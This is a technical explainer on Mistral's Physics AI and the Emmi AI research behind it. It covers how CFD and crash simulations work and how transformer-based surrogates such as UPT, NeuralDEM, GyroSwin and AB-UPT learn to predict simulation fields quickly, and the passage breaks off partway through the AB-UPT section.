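# Mistral's Physics AI: how learned models predict the results of engineering simulations in seconds

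## How engineers simulate physics and what Mistral announced

Mistral, a French company best known for its language models, uses the name Physics AI for neural networks that predict the results of engineering simulations. An engineer who wants to know how air will flow around a new car body normally has a computer solve the equations of physics for that shape, which takes hours at best. A Physics AI model, trained on the results of many earlier simulations, estimates what a simulation of the new shape would produce without solving the equations.

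Mistral (2026) presented the idea on 27 May 2026 in a post aimed at manufacturers. Such a network takes as input a geometry and its boundary conditions, which are the conditions at the edges of the problem, such as how fast the air arrives. It can also take measurements from a real machine. It outputs full physical fields. A field is a quantity with a value at every point, so the network predicts the pressure everywhere on the car's surface rather than only a single figure for drag. It does this in one forward pass, a single run of the input through the network. According to Mistral, this takes seconds on one GPU, the type of processor on which most neural networks run, while the conventional route takes hours to weeks of computing per design variant.

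In the post, Mistral gave no accuracy figure of its own and named no model that readers could download. Its first physics model under its own name, the crash model Crashtral, followed in December. To show that such networks can handle problems of industrial size, Mistral cited *AB-UPT* (2025), by Alkin, Bleeker and colleagues, which describes a network for car aerodynamics. A companion post, Mistral's *Physics AI research that's shaping the industry* (2026), lists seven papers that the work is based on, covering subjects from aircraft wings to fusion plasma. Anyone who wants to know how well Physics AI works has to read those papers, which all come from researchers at the Austrian company Emmi AI and their collaborators.

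Mistral had only just bought Emmi AI, which announced the deal on 19 May 2026 and said that its team of more than 30 researchers and engineers would join Mistral that month (Emmi AI, 2026). Emmi AI is from Linz, where Mistral is now getting an office. Its chief scientist, Brandstetter (2026), writes in *Building the Frontier Lab for Industrial Engineering* that the company was founded in December 2024. The two companies did not disclose the price, but *Mistral AI Buys Vienna's Emmi AI In +€300M Bid*, in the French Tech Journal, cites sources who put it close to €300 million in cash and stock. Emmi AI had raised €15 million a year earlier.

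Mistral's announcement also lists what Physics AI is not. It is not a language model trained on simulation data, because its architecture, training objective and evaluation are all different. It is not a regression on a single geometry either, since one model should serve an entire family of designs. And it does not replace solvers in every regime. A solver is a program that computes physical behaviour by solving the governing equations numerically. Mistral still reserves solvers for "verification and edge cases", while the networks take over most of the rounds in which a team tries out shapes.

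### A conventional run, from drawing to result

Mistral describes the usual workflow as preparing the geometry, dividing it into a mesh, setting the boundary conditions, queuing the job on a computing cluster and waiting. The company says this routine looks much as it did in 2006. Each step involves a good deal of work, as a public example shows. In *DrivAerML*, Ashton, Fliessbach and colleagues (2024) simulated the airflow around 500 variants of the DrivAer, a generic car shape that aerodynamics researchers share, so that others could train networks on the results. They chose methods that carmakers use, so their runs fairly represent industrial practice in computational fluid dynamics (CFD), the numerical simulation of flowing air or liquid.

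A run starts with a file from a computer-aided design (CAD) program, which describes the surface of the object. The solver needs that surface to be watertight, which means it must be fully closed and must not pass through itself. Raw CAD models of real products seldom meet this requirement. Repairing one by hand can take weeks, according to *Fluid Intelligence* (Ashton, Brandstetter and Mishra, 2025), a guide to CFD for machine-learning researchers. Software can instead wrap a new surface around the faulty one, but this introduces small errors in shape. The DrivAerML runs avoided most of these problems because all 500 cars came from one clean model, which the researchers reshaped by varying 16 parameters.

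Engineers next divide the space around the car into small cells, which together form the mesh. Each DrivAerML mesh had about 160 million cells, and the meshing software took less than an hour to make it. Seven thin layers of cells cover the bodywork, the innermost only 0.75 mm thick, because the speed of the air changes steeply close to a surface. Cells are also packed more densely around the mirrors, under the floor and in the wake behind the car. A finer mesh brings the result closer to the true solution of the equations, but every extra cell adds computing time, so engineers concentrate cells where they expect the flow to be complicated.

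The boundary conditions then specify the situation to be simulated. In DrivAerML, the air arrives at 38.889 metres per second (140 km/h) and the wheels do not turn. The car blocks only about 0.25% of the simulated space's cross-section, so the outer walls hardly disturb the flow. A different speed or a side wind would require a new run. To cover all the conditions in which a plane may fly, an aircraft maker may have to simulate hundreds or thousands of such combinations for a single shape.

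Now the solver has a shape, a mesh and a set of conditions, and it needs the physics. For air and water that means the Navier–Stokes equations. At the speed of a car the density of air hardly changes, which permits the simpler "incompressible" form:

$$\rho\,\frac{\partial \vec{u}}{\partial t} + \rho\,(\vec{u} \cdot \nabla)\,\vec{u} = \vec{f} - \nabla p + \mu \nabla^2 \vec{u}$$

$$\nabla \cdot \vec{u} = 0$$

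The unknowns are the velocity $\vec{u}$ and the pressure $p$ at every point and moment. The density $\rho$ and the viscosity $\mu$ are properties of the fluid. Viscosity measures how strongly the fluid resists shearing.

The first equation is Newton's second law for a small parcel of air, with mass times acceleration on the left and the forces on the right. Acceleration has two parts. The term $\partial \vec{u}/\partial t$ is the change of velocity over time at a fixed spot. The term $(\vec{u} \cdot \nabla)\vec{u}$ is the change a parcel undergoes as it moves to where the flow has a different speed or direction, as when air speeds up over the edge of a roof. On the right, $-\nabla p$ is the push from high pressure towards low pressure, $\mu \nabla^2 \vec{u}$ is the internal friction that pulls the parcel towards the velocity of its neighbours, and $\vec{f}$ is any outside force, such as gravity.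 The second equation is conservation of mass, which here means that as much fluid leaves any small volume as enters it.

No formula gives the solution for a shape like a car, so the solver approximates it cell by cell. OpenFOAM, the open-source program behind DrivAerML, uses the finite volume method, as most commercial CFD programs do. For each cell, the program adds up the mass and momentum that pass through the faces, and the totals must balance. Each cell has four unknowns, pressure and three components of velocity, so 160 million cells have about 640 million unknowns, each of which depends on the neighboring cells. The solver starts with a guess, measures the imbalance in every cell (the residual), and corrects the guess by solving a very large system of linear equations. It repeats this until the residual is close to zero.

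For a flow that changes over time, the solver has to do this at each time step. These simulations typically use steps of tenths of a millisecond and have to cover several seconds before the averages settle, so they need ten thousand steps or more. A typical DrivAerML run took about 40 hours on 1,536 processor cores. That is roughly 61,000 core-hours for one shape at one speed, and about 30 million for the whole set of 500.

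Part of this slowness comes from the hardware. *Fluid Intelligence*, by Ashton and colleagues, notes that solvers typically finish about ten times sooner on GPUs. When a network on a GPU is compared with a solver on a conventional cluster, some of the speedup therefore comes from the hardware. Still, a 40-hour simulation would take four hours on GPUs, while the network needs seconds.

### Why turbulence forces approximations

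Forty hours is already the price of a compromise, because the DrivAerML runs did not solve the Navier–Stokes equations in full. Nobody does for a whole car. The obstacle is turbulence, the chaotic swirling that sets in when the term $(\vec{u} \cdot \nabla)\vec{u}$ outweighs the friction term $\mu \nabla^2 \vec{u}$. Engineers express the ratio between the two as the Reynolds number,

$$Re = \frac{\rho U L}{\mu},$$

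where $U$ is the speed of the oncoming air and $L$ a typical length of the object. For DrivAerML, with the wheelbase of 2.786 metres as the length, it comes to about 7.2 million, and at that value the flow over most of the car is turbulent. Large eddies break up into smaller ones, and those into smaller ones again, until at a tiny scale friction turns their motion into heat.

A simulation that captured all of these eddies, called a direct numerical simulation, would need cells smaller than the smallest eddy and correspondingly short time steps. The computation required grows as the cube of the Reynolds number, so doubling the car's speed increases it eightfold. Ashton, Fliessbach and colleagues expect it to remain too much for simulating road vehicles "for decades to come". Engineers therefore compute some of the turbulence and use a model for the rest, and the main methods differ in how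 much they model.

The cheapest of them, and the industrial standard, is RANS, short for Reynolds-averaged Navier–Stokes. It gives up on individual eddies altogether. Every quantity $\phi$, whether pressure or a component of velocity, splits into a mean and a fluctuation,

$$\phi(\vec{x}, t) = \bar{\phi}(\vec{x}) + \phi'(\vec{x}, t),$$

and the solver looks only for the mean. This would be simple if the fluctuations vanished on averaging. Taken singly they do, but the troublesome term in the equations multiplies velocity by velocity, and the average of a product of two fluctuations is generally not zero. The averaged equations therefore contain a leftover, the Reynolds stress, and nothing in them determines its value. Someone has to supply it. The usual assumption is that turbulence acts on the mean flow like additional viscosity:

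$$-\rho\,\overline{u_i' u_j'} = 2\mu_t\,\bar{S}_{ij} - \tfrac{2}{3}\,\rho k\,\delta_{ij}$$

The left side is the leftover, and $i$ and $j$ stand for directions in space. On the right, $\bar{S}_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\partial \bar{u}_i/\partial x_j + \partial \bar{u}_j/\partial x_i)$ measures how strongly the mean flow shears, and $\mu_t$ is the "eddy viscosity", which further formulas have to estimate. The last term accounts for the energy $k$ of the fluctuations, and $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 when the two directions are the same and 0 otherwise.

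A RANS simulation of a car takes a few hours. The results are good where the air follows the bodywork, but unreliable where it comes away from the surface in large swirls. Engineers call this separation, and it happens behind every car.

Large-eddy simulation (LES) draws the line by size. The solver computes the big eddies as they move and models only those too small for the mesh. A common recipe, the Smagorinsky–Lilly model, again adds viscosity:

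$$\mu_{sgs} = \rho (C_s \Delta)^2 |\tilde{S}|$$

Here $\Delta$ is roughly the width of a cell, $|\tilde{S}|$ is the local rate of shearing, and $C_s$ is a constant between about 0.1 and 0.2. With smaller cells, the added viscosity shrinks and the simulation depends less on the model. But eddies near the surface of a car are tiny, and tracking them takes orders of magnitude more computation than RANS.

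Hybrid methods use RANS in the thin layer of air next to the bodywork and LES in the separated flow, where the eddies are larger. A run takes from one night to a few days. Hybrid methods are the most detailed that the car industry uses routinely, and the simulations in the DrivAerML dataset were run with one.

Ashton, Fliessbach and colleagues checked their simulation method against Ford's wind-tunnel measurements of the original car, and of the same car with deflectors in front of the wheels. Pressure along the centre of the body agreed closely. Vertical force and the wakes of the front wheels agreed less well. The researchers plausibly attribute this to differences between an open road and a wind tunnel, since other groups' simulations deviated in the same way. The check covers only two shapes, so the method's accuracy for the other variants has to be assumed.

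Switching from RANS to LES changes the equations that the computer solves, so there is "no universal PDE for industrial CFD", as Ashton and colleagues write in *Fluid Intelligence* (a PDE is a partial differential equation, such as Navier–Stokes). A network trained on RANS results learns the errors of RANS along with the physics, so even if its predictions match the solver's results perfectly, they are only as accurate as those results.

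### From surface pressure to drag and lift

A large simulation can produce terabytes of data, but a designer mostly wants a few numbers from it. For a car, the main ones are drag, the force that holds it back, and lift, the force that pushes it up or, when negative, presses it onto the road. Drag affects fuel consumption and the range of an electric car, and lift affects how the car corners.

Both come from adding up what the air does to each patch of the surface. Alkin and colleagues write the total force as

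$$\mathbf{F} = \oint_{S} \left[ -(p - p_{\infty})\,\mathbf{n} + \boldsymbol{\tau}_w \right] dS$$

where $S$ is the surface of the car, $p$ the pressure on a patch, $p_\infty$ the pressure far away, $\mathbf{n}$ an arrow of length one that points straight out of the patch, and $\boldsymbol{\tau}_w$ the friction of the air as it rubs along. On a mesh the integral is simply a sum over all the surface cells. At the nose of the car the pressure is higher than in the distance, and the minus sign turns that into a push backwards. At the tail the pressure is usually lower than in the distance. The outward arrow points backwards there, two minus signs cancel, and the suction pulls the car back as well.

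The force depends on speed and size, so engineers divide both out to compare designs:

$$C_d = \frac{2\,\mathbf{F} \cdot \mathbf{e}_{flow}}{\rho v^2 A_{ref}}, \qquad C_l = \frac{2\,\mathbf{F} \cdot \mathbf{e}_{lift}}{\rho v^2 A_{ref}}$$

$C_d$ is the drag coefficient and $C_l$ is the lift coefficient. The products with $\mathbf{e}_{flow}$ and $\mathbf{e}_{lift}$ give the components of the force along the airflow and at right angles to it. $v$ is the speed of the oncoming air, and $A_{ref}$ is a reference area, usually the frontal area for cars.

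Car aerodynamicists measure the drag coefficient in steps of 0.001, called drag counts. At DrivAerML's speed of 140 km/h and frontal area of 2.17 square metres, with air at about 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre, one count is a force of about 2 newtons, the weight of a 200-gram object. The DrivAerML solver ran until the disturbance from its arbitrary starting state had passed and the statistical uncertainty in the average drag had fallen to ±1.5 counts. A network's error in predicting drag should be compared with that uncertainty, because it is present in the "true" values too.

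The force formula contains only quantities on the surface, but a solver still has to compute the air all around the car to find the pressure on the bodywork. A network can predict the surface values directly, without computing the surrounding air, and Alkin and colleagues cite this as one source of its efficiency.

### Solid structures and crashes

Engineers simulate how solid structures deform with finite element analysis (FEA). The mesh divides the object itself, not the space around it, into small elements that join at points called nodes, and the main unknown is how far each node moves. The movement of its nodes determines how much an element stretches or bends (its strain). From the strain and the material's properties, the solver calculates the internal forces per unit of area (the stress), and from the stress, the forces with which the element pushes back on its nodes. For a bracket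 under a steady load, the solver finds the position where all the forces balance. In a car crash the forces don't balance, so the solver calculates the acceleration of every node, moves the nodes a tiny step forward in time, and repeats the process.

NVIDIA's *Training AI Physics Models for Transient Structural Mechanics Simulations* (2026) ranks crash simulations among the most complex computations in engineering, because a crash is over in milliseconds and is highly non-linear, meaning the response is out of proportion to the load. A beam that bends a little under one force, for example, may fold up under a slightly larger one. The mesh of a production car can have more than 20 million nodes. DEVELOP3D's *Luminary launches Shift-Crash, AI for full-vehicle crash prediction* gives 10 to 12 hours as typical for simulating one frontal crash at 56 km/h. Mistral's post on Crashtral gives up to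 24 hours for the most detailed models, on hundreds or thousands of processor cores. If an engineer then makes one beam slightly thicker, the solver has to run the whole simulation again.

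## How a network learns to reproduce a solver's results

Mistral's Physics AI models are what engineers call surrogate models, which learn from a solver's earlier runs to approximate its results with less computation. The solver itself doesn't learn from those runs, so after simulating 500 cars, it starts on the 501st with the same crude guess as on the first.

### Training, step by step

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. If the weights are random, so is the output. Training adjusts the weights until the output resembles the solver's. In a typical example, from the first version of the AB-UPT paper (February 2025), Alkin and colleagues trained an earlier network, GP-UPT, on the DrivAerML cars.

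The solver runs are done before training begins. Alkin and colleagues used 80% of the 500 cars for training, 10% for comparing settings and 10% for the final test. The test cars must stay out of training because a network with so many weights can do well on the training cars just by memorising them.

Each result contains values at about 8.8 million points on the bodywork, too many to process at once, so each training step uses one car and a random sample of 40,000 of its points. The coordinates of these points are the network's only information about the car's shape. The network also receives a second random set of positions and must predict the pressure at each one.

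The predictions then have to be compared with the solver's values. A common measure is the mean squared error,

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{K'} \sum_{j=1}^{K'} \lVert \hat{v}_j - v_j \rVert^2$$

where $K'$ is the number of positions, $\hat{v}_j$ the prediction at position $j$ and $v_j$ the solver's value there. If the network predicts −180 and −90 pascals where the solver found −200 and −100, it is off by 20 and 10. The squares are 400 and 100, and the error is their average, 250.

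Last comes the adjustment. For every weight $\theta$, calculus gives the gradient, which is the rate at which the error would grow if that weight increased. Each weight then moves a little in the opposite direction:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta}$$

The step size $\eta$ was 0.0001 for GP-UPT. Alkin and colleagues used LION, a method that refines this rule but keeps its basic idea. Training then moves to the next car, and makes about 400,000 adjustments in 1,000 passes through about 400 training cars.

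Each training step uses a new sample of less than half a percent of a car's surface points. Larger samples did not change the error significantly, probably because neighbouring points on a smooth panel have almost the same pressure.

The Navier–Stokes equations appear nowhere in this procedure. Anything the network learns about physics comes from the examples, so there is no reason to trust it on shapes or speeds very different from those in the examples.

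### Why the network needs no iterations

*Universal Physics Transformers* (Alkin, Fürst et al., 2024) describes what a standard flow solver has to do at each time step. No equation gives the pressure directly, so the solver assumes a pressure and computes the velocities that follow from it. These velocities violate conservation of mass. To fix this, the solver computes a new pressure and corrects the velocities. The new pressure then no longer fits the corrected velocities, so the solver repeats the process, usually several thousand times, until the values converge.

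A surrogate learns to predict the finished result directly from the starting point, without going through this search. It is trained only on those two things, taken from runs in which the solver has already done the searching. A forward pass sends the input through a fixed number of layers and uses the same amount of arithmetic for an easy shape as for a difficult one.

For flows that change over time, a network also saves computation by taking longer time steps than a solver, which becomes unstable if its steps are too long. In the channel-flow simulations that Alkin and colleagues made for their tests, the solver needed steps of 0.0005 to 0.05 seconds, while their network advanced the flow one second at a time.

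A forward pass doesn't produce a residual, the number a solver computes to check its own answer, so the engineer loses that check. The pass also takes the same time whether the prediction is good or bad.

### Neural operators

Most neural networks map a list of numbers of fixed length to another list of fixed length. This is awkward for engineering because meshes differ in the number and position of their cells. The underlying fields don't depend on the mesh. Each field is a function that has a value even where a mesh has no cell.

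An operator takes one function as input and outputs another. Differentiation is an operator, since it turns $x^2$ into $2x$. A solver is also an operator. It turns the velocity field at one moment into the velocity field at a later one, or the shape of a car into the pressure on its surface. A neural operator is a network $\hat{\mathcal{G}}$ that learns to approximate an operator $\mathcal{G}$ from example pairs $(u_i, v_i)$, where $v_i = \mathcal{G}(u_i)$. The functions in each pair are known only at sampled points, but a good neural operator gives consistent answers however many points there are and wherever they lie.

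A common way to build one is in three parts:

$$\hat{\mathcal{G}} = \mathcal{D} \circ \mathcal{A} \circ \mathcal{E}$$

The formula reads from right to left. The encoder $\mathcal{E}$ turns the sampled input into a compact internal description, a set of vectors called the latent state. The approximator $\mathcal{A}$ models the physics by converting this into a description of the output. The decoder $\mathcal{D}$ then gives the value of the output at any coordinate, whether or not it is a point on the original simulation's mesh.

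### Attention

In the networks behind Physics AI, all three parts rely on the transformer, the architecture that also underlies language models. A transformer works on tokens, each of which is a vector of numbers that stands for one piece of the input. In a language model the piece is a fragment of a word, and here it is a point or a small region of space. Tokens take in information from one another through an operation called attention:

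$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q K^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V$$

The network multiplies each token by three learned matrices to get its query, key and value vectors. The matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ contain these vectors for all tokens, one per row, and $d$ is the length of each vector. The product $QK^\top$ compares every query with every key. For each token, the softmax function turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of all the values.

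Suppose that $d$ is 4 and one token has the query $(2, 0, 1, 0)$. Three tokens have the keys $(1, 3, 2, 0)$, $(1, 0, 0, 5)$ and $(0, 1, 0, 2)$. Multiplying the query with each key, entry by entry, and adding up gives 4, 2 and 0. Division by $\sqrt{4} = 2$ leaves scores of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax raises $e$ to each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides by their sum of 11.11. The weights are therefore 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the values are single numbers, say 10, 4 and −2, the output is

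$$0.67 \times 10 + 0.24 \times 4 + 0.09 \times (-2) \approx 7.5$$

so the first token dominates. Training adjusts the three matrices, and with them which points influence which. A point in the wake of a mirror, for instance, can come to depend strongly on the mirror.

In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same set of tokens. In cross-attention, the queries come from one set and the keys and values from another, so information flows from the second set into the first.

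Self-attention compares every token with every other, which takes a lot of computation. A modest mesh of 59,000 points requires about 3.5 billion comparisons in every layer, and DrivAerML's 160 million cells would require more than $10^{16}$. Most of the design work in this field goes into avoiding that many comparisons.

### The Universal Physics Transformer

The Universal Physics Transformer, or UPT, is the oldest design on Mistral's list of papers. Researchers in Linz published it in February 2024, before Emmi AI existed. It compresses the input first so that attention requires less computation.

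Alkin and colleagues tested their model on 10,000 simulations of a fluid flowing through a two-dimensional channel with one to four round obstacles. Each simulation has between 29,000 and 59,000 mesh points and covers 100 seconds. The encoder picks 2,048 of the points at random as "supernodes", and each supernode collects information from the points within a certain radius. Random selection puts more supernodes where the mesh is dense, which is where whoever made the mesh expected complicated flow. The supernodes exchange information through self-attention, and cross-attention finally condenses them into 512 tokens, regardless of the mesh's size.

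The approximator, another transformer, uses the 512 tokens for one moment to predict the 512 tokens for one second later. Applying it 100 times covers the whole simulation. The decoder turns any coordinate into a query and uses cross-attention to predict the velocity and pressure there from the tokens. The queries don't interact, so an engineer can choose how many points to evaluate.

The network can make successive predictions within the compressed state, without decoding its prediction after each second and encoding it again for the next. The paper calls this a latent rollout. It requires the encoder and decoder to undo each other, so Alkin and colleagues added two terms to the training error. One penalises the network if encoding an input and then decoding it does not return the input, and the other if decoding the compressed state's tokens and then encoding the result does not return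 the tokens.

The two kinds of rollout were about equally accurate but differed greatly in speed. The solver took 120 seconds per simulation on 16 processors. The latent rollout took 0.3 seconds on a GPU, hence the 400-fold speedup reported in the paper. It took 3 seconds on the same 16 processors as the solver, so a factor of 40 comes from the method and a factor of 10 from the GPU. With decoding and encoding at every step, the network took 46 seconds on those processors, less than three times faster than the solver, so most of the speedup depends on staying in the compressed state.

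A second test shows that a model can predict the pressure on a car from a heavily compressed representation. On a small set of 889 simulated cars, with about 3,600 surface points each, UPT used 64 tokens. GINO, an older neural operator, used a regular grid of 64 × 64 × 64, or 262,144 cells. Their errors were practically the same (2.31 for UPT and 2.34 for GINO on the paper's scale), but one pass through the training data took UPT 4 seconds and GINO 900. When the models were also given the distance of each grid cell from the car, GINO's error was slightly lower, at 2.14 against 2.24 for UPT.

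These problems were small by today's standards. The later networks for cars kept the supernodes but no longer stepped through time, since car designers mostly want the time-averaged flow. AB-UPT also replaced the tightly compressed state with a larger set of "anchor points", which exchange information with one another and pass it to all the other points.

### How errors build up over time

Where time does matter, a network that steps forward works with its own earlier predictions. Any error in the first step becomes part of the input to the second. A simple model shows what can happen. Suppose that each step adds a fresh error $\varepsilon$ and multiplies the error already present by a factor $a$. After $n$ steps the total is

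$$e_n = \varepsilon\,\frac{a^n - 1}{a - 1}$$

or simply $n\varepsilon$ if $a$ is exactly 1. Take a fresh error of 0.1% per step. With $a = 1$, the total after 100 steps is 10%. With $a = 1.05$ it is about 260%, and the prediction is worthless. With $a = 0.95$ it never exceeds 2%. So accuracy over a single step, which is what training usually measures, says little about accuracy after a hundred.

During training, the network's inputs are states computed by a solver, but in use it must work from its own slightly distorted predictions, which it hasn't been trained to handle. Turbulent flows are also chaotic, so even two solver runs with almost the same starting point drift apart. A network can't be expected to match the solver moment by moment for such flows, so comparing averages over time is a fairer test.

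One remedy is to train the network on several steps in a row, so that the training includes its own errors. *Automotive Crash Dynamics Modeling Accelerated with Machine Learning* (2025) reports that a network trained this way closely predicted the movement of a car's footwell throughout a simulated crash. The predicted accelerations were much less accurate, possibly because training measured only errors in displacement.

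The other solution is to avoid the chain. NVIDIA's *Structural Mechanics* (2026), a guide to its software for crash surrogates, describes a "one-shot" option that predicts the whole sequence in a single forward pass and a "time-conditional" option that takes the desired moment as an input. Mistral's Crashtral also predicts any moment directly.

### NeuralDEM: grain and powder

Both approaches occur in one paper from November 2024. Alkin, Kronlachner and colleagues (2024), in *NeuralDEM*, built surrogates for the flow of loose material such as grain, ore or pharmaceutical powder. The standard solver for this is the discrete element method (DEM), which follows every particle separately by Newton's second law:

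$$\frac{\mathrm{d}}{\mathrm{d}t}\, m_i \vec{v}_i = \vec{F}_i^{(\mathrm{ext})} + \vec{F}_i^{(\mathrm{pc})} + \vec{F}_i^{(\mathrm{pf})}$$

The forces on particle $i$ are gravity, contact with other particles and walls, and the push of any surrounding air. Contacts behave like very stiff springs, so the time steps must be microseconds long, but the industrial process may take hours.

The first test case was a hopper, a funnel-shaped container that empties through a hole at the bottom. The researchers simulated 1,000 of them, each with about 250,000 particles, varying the slope of the walls and the friction between particles. A hopper empties slowly and predictably, and the slope, the friction and the time elapsed are enough to determine its state. The network therefore takes only these numbers and predicts the state at any moment directly, without computing the earlier moments first. On the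 test hoppers, its predicted draining time was off by 0.19 seconds on average. It also reproduced the difference between material that sinks evenly and material that rushes down a central channel while the rest stays put.

DEM requires the friction between individual particles as an input. Nobody can measure this directly, so engineers have to find it by trial and error for each material. Alkin and colleagues partly removed this drawback by training a version of the network that instead takes two properties of the bulk material, both of which a standard laboratory device can measure. Its error in draining time was 0.40 seconds, twice that of the original network but still small for a process that takes up to 40 seconds.

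The solver took 3 hours per hopper on 16 processor cores. The network took 1.4 seconds on a GPU, or 8 seconds to produce results for all 250,000 particles. On the same 16 cores, the network took 41 seconds, which is more than 250 times faster than the solver.

The second case, a fluidised bed reactor, was much harder. Air blown in from below makes a bed of particles bubble and churn like a boiling liquid, and the motion is chaotic. The simulations had 500,000 particles and a mesh of 160,000 cells for the air. Here the network, which has 850 million weights, has to advance step by step. Each step covers 0.01 seconds, which takes the DEM solver 4,000 steps.

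The design extends UPT with several parallel transformers, or branches. One models the movement of the particles and another the air, and they exchange information in every layer. A third predicts how well the particles have mixed; it uses information from the other two but can't influence them. This third branch is necessary because the network predicts a smooth field of movement instead of tracking individual particles, and particles moved along that field would soon overlap. So the network learns the quantities engineers care about as separate fields.

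The researchers trained the network on 360 sequences of 3 seconds each, then ran it for 28 seconds, or 2,800 steps. The average density and air speed at each place in the reactor stayed close to the solver's, and the total mass did not drift, although the design does not guarantee that mass is conserved. Runs of up to 100 seconds also remained stable. However, the 28-second comparison used only four simulations, all in a reactor of the same shape.

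Simulating three seconds in the reactor took the solver 6 hours on 64 cores and the network 11 seconds on a GPU. The network was nearly 2,000 times faster but still slower than real time, and only the hopper achieved the "real-time simulation" in the paper's title. Alkin and colleagues acknowledge that both cases are smaller and simpler than real industrial plants, and that the network needs a lot of data to handle new shapes and materials. The branches were the more lasting contribution. AB-UPT uses the same idea, with separate branches for the car's shape, its surface and the surrounding air.

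### GyroSwin: turbulence in fusion plasma

A more recent attempt to predict a chaotic system comes from fusion research. A fusion reactor has to use magnetic fields to confine a plasma, a gas of charged particles at hundreds of millions of degrees. Turbulence in the plasma carries heat out to the walls, and designers need to know how much. In *GyroSwin*, Paischer, Galletti and colleagues (2025) trained a surrogate for the simulations that calculate this heat flow. The team included researchers from the university in Linz, the UK Atomic Energy Authority and Emmi AI.

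These simulations are unusually large because the solver has to record how many particles at each position have each velocity. After some simplification, the result is a function of five variables, three for position and two for velocity. Even on a coarse grid, one snapshot has 11 million grid points. Designers usually use "quasilinear" models instead, which treat each wave in the plasma separately and estimate the combined effect with a fitted formula. These models leave out zonal flows, which are bands of moving plasma that limit the turbulence by tearing eddies apart.

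GyroSwin works on the full five-dimensional data. To keep attention affordable, it divides the data into small blocks and lets tokens interact only within their block. In every other layer the blocks shift by half their width, so information gradually spreads across the whole grid. This is the method of the Swin transformer, an existing network for images, extended from two dimensions to five. The network predicts three things at once, and its training error is a weighted sum:

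$$\mathcal{L} = w_f \mathcal{L}_f + w_\phi \mathcal{L}_\phi + w_Q \mathcal{L}_Q$$

The terms stand for the five-dimensional function $f$, the electric potential $\phi$ and the heat flow $Q$. Both $\phi$ and $Q$ can be computed by integrating $f$, but small errors in $f$ could add up, so the network also learns $\phi$ and $Q$ directly.

Paischer and colleagues ran 255 simulations and kept 11 for testing, six with settings within the range of the training data and five with settings outside it. The network started from a turbulent state and advanced step by step, and they compared its average heat flow at the end with the solver's. A model that always predicted zero would have an error of about 120.

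| Method | Training simulations | Error within the training range | Error outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasilinear model | 48 | 89.5 | 95.2 |
| Gaussian process regression | 48 | 43.8 | 59.3 |
| GyroSwin | 48 | 47.4 | 59.2 |
| GyroSwin, smallest version | 241 | 16.4 | 16.7 |
| GyroSwin, largest version | 241 | 18.4 | 26.4 |

Four other neural networks that received the same 48 simulations all scored about 120. Their errors built up over the steps until the predicted turbulence died away and no heat flowed. GyroSwin avoided this, but with 48 simulations it was no better than Gaussian process regression, a simple statistical method that uses only the reactor settings and no data on the plasma. GyroSwin's large improvement came with five times the data, and the paper doesn't report how Gaussian process regression performs with the same amount.

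The simple method can't reproduce the turbulence itself. The largest GyroSwin, with about a billion weights, reproduced the zonal flows, which, according to the paper, no earlier surrogate could do. Its predictions stayed correlated with the solver's for about 110 steps, compared with 49 for the smallest version on familiar settings. However, the researchers used a lenient threshold, counting steps until the correlation fell below 0.1, whereas the threshold in the UPT paper was 0.8. They acknowledge that errors accumulate, and suggest that a future network should generate typical turbulent states directly instead of stepping towards them.

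GyroSwin is about a thousand times faster than the solver, which already used a simplified treatment of the electrons. The researchers chose this treatment because it made a large training set practical to compute.

### Learning from cheap simulations first

GyroSwin's dependence on the number of training simulations is a general problem, because the most accurate simulations take too much computation to run by the thousand. The GP-UPT experiment of February 2025 tested a way around it. Alkin and colleagues first trained the network on DrivAerNet, a public set of 4,000 car simulations that use RANS, the method that averages out all turbulence and needs relatively little computation. DrivAerNet's meshes have 8 to 16 million cells, a tenth or less of DrivAerML's. The researchers then continued training on DrivAerML's more computationally demanding hybrid simulations. The first stage is called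 pre-training and the second fine-tuning.

Pre-training used simulations that take less compute than DrivAerML's. A pre-trained network that then learned from half of the DrivAerML training runs did 1% better than a network that started from random weights and learned from all of them, so pre-training in effect replaced slightly more than half of those runs. That is about 200 runs at 61,000 core-hours each, or 12 million core-hours. With all the DrivAerML training runs, pre-training reduced the error on the test cars by 40%.

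This makes sense physically, since RANS is inaccurate mainly in the separated flow at the rear. A network that has learned the rest of the flow from RANS examples can use examples from the more compute-intensive method to correct that part. The experiment shows that a network can transfer what it learned from one simulation method to a more compute-intensive one. However, it was a favourable case because both datasets consist of variants of the same DrivAer car, so it doesn't establish that a network can transfer between kinds of vehicle.

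Other groups have since taken up pre-training. MIT researchers developed GeoPT, which pre-trains networks on geometry, and also tested it on DrivAerML. Scientific Computing World reports that the aim is to let models handle new physical conditions without extensive retraining. Paischer and colleagues plan to apply the approach used in GP-UPT for cars to plasma, using their simplified simulations for the first stage of training a more accurate model.

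## How AB-UPT predicts over 100 million points on one GPU

Mistral cites AB-UPT (Anchored-Branched Universal Physics Transformer) as its example of a network that works at industrial scale. The design grew out of UPT and GP-UPT. *NeuralCFD* (Bleeker, Dorfer and colleagues, 2025) presented GP-UPT in February 2025. That June, Emmi AI released a rewritten version of the paper that replaced GP-UPT with AB-UPT. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* has since published the rewritten paper, according to Emmi AI's *AB-UPT Sets New Benchmarks Across Major CFD Datasets* (2025).

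The network predicts about a billion numbers per car with only 8.8 million weights. The surface of a DrivAerML car has 8.8 million points, and at each one the network predicts four numbers: the pressure and the three components of the air's friction. The surrounding air has about 140 million points by the AB-UPT paper's count, and at each of these the network predicts seven: the pressure, three components of velocity and three of vorticity, which describes how fast the air spins at a point and around which axis.

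### One car through the network

The first of the network's three branches, the geometry branch, starts with about 64,000 points from the car's surface. The only input for each point is its coordinates, which the network expands into a longer vector using sine and cosine waves of different frequencies. As in UPT, randomly chosen supernodes (here 16,384) collect information from the points around them. The network processes the positions of these neighbours relative to the supernode, so it can learn to recognise a sharp edge wherever it is on the car. It adds the supernode's own position afterwards. One layer of self-attention then lets the supernodes exchange information. The result is 16,384 geometry tokens of 192 numbers each, which describe the shape but contain no predictions yet.

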